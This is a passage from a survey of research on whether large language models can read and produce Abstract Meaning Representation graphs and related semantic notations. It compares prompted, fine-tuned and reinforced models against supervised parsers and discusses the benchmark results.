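Many individual results changed in ways these averages don't show. On paraphrases, the graph helped in 16% of cases and hurt in 20%. Sometimes the problem was AMR itself. For example, the graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans" looks more like the graph for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" than the one for a disappointing final performance. In a separate test on naming people and places, removing parts of the graph from the prompt made little difference, while removing parts of the text hurt performance far more.

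GPT-4 could read the graphs, at least in part. Jin and colleagues checked 50 paraphrase problems by hand and found that GPT-4 listed the similarities and differences between two graphs with an F-score of 97%, but its final answer followed from its list only 80% of the time. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, found that smaller models could also read AMR to some extent. With three examples, Llama 3.1 scored 48% on a question-answering test when given only the graph of the passage, 59% with only the text, and 52% with both. The graphs did help Llama summarise long dialogues when it had no examples, raising the similarity to human summaries from 66% to 76%. With three examples, the gain was only one point.

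Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SR-LLM*, blamed the poor results on the code-like notation, the same suspicion that led to the plain-language test. They turned the graphs, along with syntax trees and logical formulas, into English descriptions. Averaged over the three kinds of structure, the raw versions lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama's paraphrase score from 41.6 to 36.4, while the descriptions raised it to 44.8. For the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions raised the score only from 75.8 to 76.5. The largest gain came from training Llama on a mixture of plain text and raw structures, after which it scored 81.0 on paraphrase with the structures in the prompt and 68.7 without them.

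Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, could not reproduce that gain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on nine of Zhang and colleagues' ten tasks and on four harder ones with longer texts. AMR gave no consistent benefit on any of the 13. On the nine shared tasks, only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, one for AMR and one against, which is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

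The earlier gain seems to have come from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' text-only Llama scored 35.5 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while Nguyen and colleagues' version scored 90.9, close to the score of BERT, a much older and smaller model. Nguyen's team also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama once per setting, with mixed results.

To find out why AMR didn't help, they measured how well a model could predict a description of a sentence's relations. They took 178 sentences from the paraphrase data and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each AMR graph into short English statements. They then calculated the model's perplexity on those statements:

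perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the statements, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between four equally likely tokens. If the graph contains relations the model had not extracted from the sentence, adding the graph to the prompt should lower the perplexity. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues also tried a list of the graph's concepts without any of the relations.

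| Model | Sentence only | With full graph | With concept list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Qwen, no further training | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Llama, trained to read AMR | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.24 |
| Qwen, trained to read AMR | 3.98 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

For the untrained Llama, the concept list accounted for about 90% of the improvement. For the untrained Qwen, it helped more than the full graph did. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the models already extract the relations from the text, so the graph adds nothing. They suggested that the concept list helps only by making short, factual statements seem more likely. The list probably also supplies vocabulary. For the sentence "'Captain' was hulked in 1739, and eventually broken up in 1762", it includes "ship", which is not in the sentence but is probably in the description.

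The same numbers would appear if the models had not learned to interpret the relations and made little use of the graph. Nguyen and colleagues anticipated this, so they trained some of the models to write sentences from AMR graphs before the main training. These models came close to the best published system at that task, so they could clearly read the notation, yet the full graph still helped them hardly more than the concept list. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model that can read a graph may still make little use of it when it also has the sentence. A useful further test would be to swap the roles in the graphs. If the perplexity did not rise, the models were probably not using the relations.

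The paraphrase scores are perhaps better evidence that the models pick up relations from text. Many sentence pairs in the paraphrase dataset contain nearly the same words in a different order, so comparing vocabulary is not enough to identify paraphrases. Both 8-billion-parameter models scored about 93 without any graph. But they had trained on thousands of such pairs, and a yes-or-no answer about two sentences requires far less than a full account of either one.

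## Later tests on larger datasets and newer models

Later researchers ran models on whole test sets, rather than the 30 sentences Ettinger and colleagues used, and scored the graphs with a program. The resulting averages are much more reliable, but nobody knows how many of the graphs an expert would accept. Some of the studies also break the errors down by type.

### Prompted models on full test sets

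Li and Fowlie tested versions of GPT-3.5 on the 1,371 test sentences of AMR 2.0, and GPT-4o on the 1,898 of AMR 3.0. They repaired the graphs by program and put placeholders for any still unreadable, much as Ettinger and colleagues had. These are the best Smatch scores for each kind of prompt, out of 100:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, AMR 2.0 | GPT-4o, AMR 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 14 | – |
| One example | 41 | – |
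| One example, worked step by step | 36 | 55 |
| Two stages, arguments and then modifiers | 49 | – |
| Five examples | 50 | 60 |

The best supervised parser in their comparison, LeakDistill, scored 86.1 on AMR 2.0 and 84.6 on AMR 3.0. GPT-4o's score of 60 is closer to the 58 that JAMR, a 2014 parser, scored on an early AMR dataset.

Formatting errors explain little of GPT-4o's remaining gap. After repairs, 98% of the graphs it produced when given five examples were readable, and those that had needed no repair averaged only 61. When Li and Fowlie rescored the repaired graphs, ignoring verb senses raised the score from 60 to 61, and ignoring all relation labels raised it to 67. GPT-4o would therefore have been far behind even with no errors in role numbers. Most of the loss must come from wrong or missing concepts and from links between the wrong pairs of concepts.

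Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. The step-by-step prompts included one example, which showed how to build a graph piece by piece, with a comment on each piece. With one example, GPT-3.5 scored 41 using the ordinary prompt and 36 using the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o's score also fell, from 60 to 55, but this is not a fair comparison because the higher score came from a prompt with five examples.

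Li and Fowlie checked GPT-3.5's step-by-step outputs for six sentences by hand and found 96 mistakes, with at least one in every output. Many were breaches of AMR conventions, such as a single node labelled `mental-illness` where AMR needs two concepts. Others were misreadings of the sentence. One test sentence begins "Do they not realise that you don't get piles of change". GPT-3.5 treated the second negation as reversing the first, so its final graph represents them as realising that you do get piles of change. It also treated "they" as two people.

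### Which parts of AMR the models miss

To separate such failures on a larger scale, Li and Fowlie used GrAPES, a set of tests that checks a parser on one phenomenon at a time. They compared GPT-4o, given five examples, with the supervised parser AMRBART. The figures are recall, the percentage of the gold items that the parser got right:

| Phenomenon | GPT-4o | AMRBART |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that AMR splits into several concepts | 14 | 84 |
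| Commands | 4 | 66 |
| Ellipsis (words left out but understood) | 12 | 55 |
| PropBank senses and roles | 30 | 63 |
| Names, dates and other special entities | 64 | 77 |
| Average | 25 | 69 |

GPT-4o presumably knows that a teacher is a person who teaches, so its score of 14% on words like "teacher" looks like a failure to learn how AMR represents them. The result for commands suggests a similar failure. GPT-4o's graph contained the prerequisite structure for 66% of the commands, but it represented the command correctly for only 4%. The five examples it was given were chosen for their similarity to the sentence and may not have included a command, so GPT-4o may not have seen how AMR marks one.

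Two smaller categories help show whether GPT models simply give the grammatical subject the first role number, as GPT-4 may have done in the sentence from *The Little Prince*. GPT-4o produced the necessary concepts in 57% of the 83 passive cases and also linked them correctly in 47% of the 83, or about five in six of those where it had the concepts. It did much worse with verbs like "break" in "the window broke", where the subject undergoes the event but the verb isn't passive. It produced the concepts in 52% of those 48 cases and also linked them correctly in only 21% of the 48. GPT-4o seems to have recognized the change in roles when a passive marked it, but often missed it when nothing in the grammar did.

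AMRBART's advantage depends partly on having been trained on similar items. On names, dates, entity types and Wikipedia links that appear in the AMR 3.0 training set, its average recall was 93, compared with 71 for GPT-4o. On unseen items the two were almost level, at 58 and 57. (Li and Fowlie give GPT-4o's drop as 10%, but it is about 20% by their own averages.) Much of this parity comes from one odd category, AMR's links from names to their Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o found 33% of the hard, unseen links against AMRBART's 9%, probably because the addresses were in GPT-4o's training data. Without that category, the averages for unseen items are about 62 for GPT-4o and 67 for AMRBART, still a much smaller gap than on the seen items.

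Li and Fowlie attribute the weak results to the shortage of AMR in the models' training data. They contrast AMR with Python code, which is plentiful and which GPT models write far better. They also report that adding annotation guidelines to the prompt did not significantly improve the results. However, the guidelines they added were mostly a list of relation names without definitions, so this hardly tests what a model could do with the full guidelines.

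In *Context Is (Almost) Everything*, Buljan, Oepen and Øvrelid (2026) tested two versions of Llama-3.1 with no examples and with examples of varying specificity. The models often made mistakes in the bracketed format, even when reproducing structures they had already seen. The models came close to the best parsers only when the examples had graphs very similar in structure to the one they had to produce.

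This shows that Llama can fill in much of an AMR graph when given the right pattern, but someone has to find that pattern first. Li and Fowlie point out that identifying the phenomena in a sentence and finding graphs that illustrate them is already a kind of parsing. The examples may therefore give Llama part of the answer as well as the notation.

Newer models without such help can do very badly. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* reports Smatch scores of 0.12 for Qwen3-32B and 0.09 for Ministral-14B on AMR 3.0, where six trained parsers scored between 0.77 and 0.84. The two models were only a side comparison in a study of trained parsers. GPT-3.5 scored a similar 0.14 without examples, when two-thirds of its graphs were unreadable even after repairs, so bad formatting may also explain the newer models' low scores. These scores don't show that the two models analyse sentences worse than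 GPT-4o, which had five examples and a repair program.

### What training adds

Fine-tuning, or further training on sentences paired with gold parses, closes most of the gap. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) fine-tuned four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on AMR 3.0. The best was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that reached 0.804. Ho trained the models on consumer graphics cards with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

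Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used an even smaller Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the AMR 3.0 training set and then added a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage the model wrote several graphs for each sentence, a program scored them, and the training made the graphs that beat the group's average more likely. The score gave equal weight to four things:

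- whether a program could read the graph
- the share of verbs that had only the numbered roles PropBank allows them
- the share of "and" and "or" nodes whose items had the right numbering
- the Smatch score against the gold parse, squared so that low scores cost more

| Parser | AMR 3.0 | *The Little Prince* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned and reinforced | 81.9 | 78.3 |
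| SPRING | 80.2 | 81.1 |

These scores differ from those in other papers. Barta and colleagues removed the Wikipedia links, used a revised version of Smatch, and reported 80.2 for SPRING. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* reports 84.4 for the same parser under the revised metric. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little.

In the table, reinforcement learning added 2.3 points on AMR 3.0 but only 0.2 on the 143 sentences from *The Little Prince*. Some of the gain on AMR 3.0 may have come from imitating more closely how its annotators treated those kinds of text. The share of verbs with only the roles PropBank permits rose from 96.5% to 99.2% while Smatch stayed around 80, since a graph can follow PropBank throughout and still get the sentence's meaning wrong.

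The GrAPES results are more informative about AMR's conventions. After fine-tuning alone, the small Llama got 80% of the words that AMR splits into several concepts, such as "teacher", and 42% of the commands, compared with 14% and 4% for GPT-4o. The Llama has only 1 billion parameters and probably doesn't understand these words and commands better than GPT-4o does, but it had learned from thousands of graphs how AMR represents them. GPT-4o did better on words that never appear in the training set, labelling 61% of them correctly, compared with 35% for the fine-tuned Llama and 44% for the Llama after reinforcement learning.

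The scores don't show that fine-tuning only gives a model a notation for an analysis it could already do. As with the BART parsers, the training examples may have taught the analysis too. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same pairs twice, once from its ordinary starting point and once from random weights. The difference in scores would measure how much the original training on text contributed. Ho and Barta's team set out to build good parsers rather than to measure that contribution. Even a large difference would show only that the model had learned something useful for AMR, which might be vocabulary and grammar more than who did what to whom.

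Fine-tuning does not always work this well. Dinh, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Vietnamese Abstract Meaning Representation*, fine-tuned Llama 3, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on Vietnamese. Qwen3 did best, with an F-score of 0.58, which was still among the top results in a 2025 competition.

### Claude on a related notation

There seem to be no published AMR scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest test is *Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, 2026), which evaluated two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, on a related notation called Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS). Like AMR, MRS represents a sentence as a graph of predicates and their arguments, but it stays closer to the wording and also records features such as tense and number.

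MRS comes with a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. A program called ACE uses the grammar to turn sentences into graphs and graphs into sentences. Dan could therefore test the models in both directions on the same material, with three worked examples in each prompt and no extra training.

The first task was to write the sentence for a given graph. Dan scored 9,932 outputs with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference, here the original sentence:

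| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.3 |
| Earlier system trained on 72,000 pairs | 66.1 |
| The same, with about a million automatically parsed pairs added | 77.2 |

Given three examples, Opus wrote sentences about as well as a system trained on a million pairs. A sentence with the right words but the wrong meaning can score well on BLEU, so for a sample of 1,000, Dan also had ACE parse the models' sentences and compared the results with the original graphs. Opus's sentences scored 89.8 out of 100, and the original sentences, parsed the same way, scored 91.0.

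The treebank's sentences were public before either model's training ended, so memorisation could have raised the scores. Dan checked this by replacing one noun with another in 140 graphs and their reference sentences. BLEU was about three points higher on the originals than on the altered versions, which suggests some memorisation but not enough to explain the results.

The second task was to write the graph for a given sentence. Dan scored 998 newswire sentences:

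| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 5 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable graphs | 99.4% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| F-score on the graph's facts | 57.2 | 65.5 | 91.0 |
| Exact match with the gold graph | 0.6% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| Predicates named exactly | 65.5% | 73.9% | 92.8% |
| Links found between correctly named predicates | 74.1% | 84.0% | 94.8% |

ACE had a large advantage because the gold graphs are analyses from its own grammar that people selected by hand, and the component that ranks its analyses had trained on these same texts. Its 50.5% therefore doesn't measure how well an independent parser or a human annotator would do. Exact match is also a stricter standard than Ettinger and colleagues' acceptability, which allowed a graph to differ from the gold parse.

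Both models almost always wrote readable graphs, so most of their errors were in the content. Some of these errors involved the names of predicates. The grammar has separate senses `_find_v_1` and `_find_v_mental`, for example, and the models often chose a plausible but wrong sense. They also split "send back" into two predicates where the grammar has one. A model can't infer exactly which names the grammar's developers chose, however well it understands a sentence. When Dan ignored senses and links and counted only the words behind the predicates, Opus's F-score was 84.

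The models also attached arguments to the wrong predicates. Even between predicates it had named correctly, Opus missed 16% of the links, about three times as many as ACE. These errors were not just mislabelled roles, since ignoring the role labels raised Opus's score for relations only from 73.6 to 76.1. Ignoring labels had also done little for GPT-4o's AMR graphs. Dan attributes the attachment errors to the grammar's conventions too. Some probably do come from the grammar's own rules about where to attach things, but others could be real misreadings, and the totals don't separate the two.

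More examples and extended thinking did not close the gap. Dan concludes that a good score for writing sentences from graphs is no evidence that a model knows the notation. Reading a graph is easier partly because the graph supplies the predicate names, most of which anyone who knows English can recognise. Much of a sentence can also be guessed from its words alone. Still, Opus's sentences preserved nearly all of the structure that ACE could recover, which would be surprising if the model had ignored the graph's links.

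In his most useful check, Dan replaced every predicate name in the gold graphs with a nonsense string. The altered graphs scored 79.2 on Smatch, slightly above Opus (79.0) and Sonnet (77.6). Their score was so high because only about a fifth of their triples are names. On the F-score in the table, which matches predicates by name, they scored zero. A single graph submitted for every sentence scored 33.1 on Smatch.

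The figure would be lower for AMR, where names make up a larger share of the triples. The graph for "The boy wants to go" has three concepts and three relations. If nonsense replaced the concepts, the score would be 2 × 3 / (6 + 6), or 0.5. GPT-4's repaired graphs scored almost the same in 2023, although their words were mostly sensible and their errors were elsewhere. A middling Smatch score can thus come from a graph with the right structure and no meaningful content, or from one with roughly the right content in the wrong structure.

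Results were also mixed for another notation, YARN, which separates the basic structure of events and participants from features such as tense and negation. In *Semantic Parsing for Evaluating Large Language Models*, de Vergnette and Amblard (2026) had several models write YARN graphs, varying the output format and sometimes supplying part of the analysis. The results depended heavily on these choices, and no combination was best for every model. The models captured time and negation more reliably than quantification, the part of meaning that words like "every" and "some" express. In Li and Fowlie's test, however, GPT-4o scored only 32 out of 100 on negation in AMR, so a model's apparent strengths may also depend on the notation.

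### Drafts for human annotators

Correcting a flawed graph is much quicker than writing one from scratch. Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues (2025), in *HuAMR*, relied on this to make the first AMR dataset for Hungarian. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the one they trained for English, drafted the graphs, and people corrected them. The researchers then used the resulting data to train Hungarian parsers.

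How much time this saves depends on the kind of mistake. An annotator can replace a wrong verb sense in seconds, but a graph built around the wrong event may take longer to fix than to rewrite. Annotators may also be biased towards the draft, as Berzak and colleagues found in syntax. This matters especially if the corrected graphs later serve as a gold standard for other models.

For English, a supervised parser is the better source of drafts, since it makes fewer mistakes and costs little to run. A prompted model is more attractive for a language or notation without a trained parser, where even a rough draft may be better than none.
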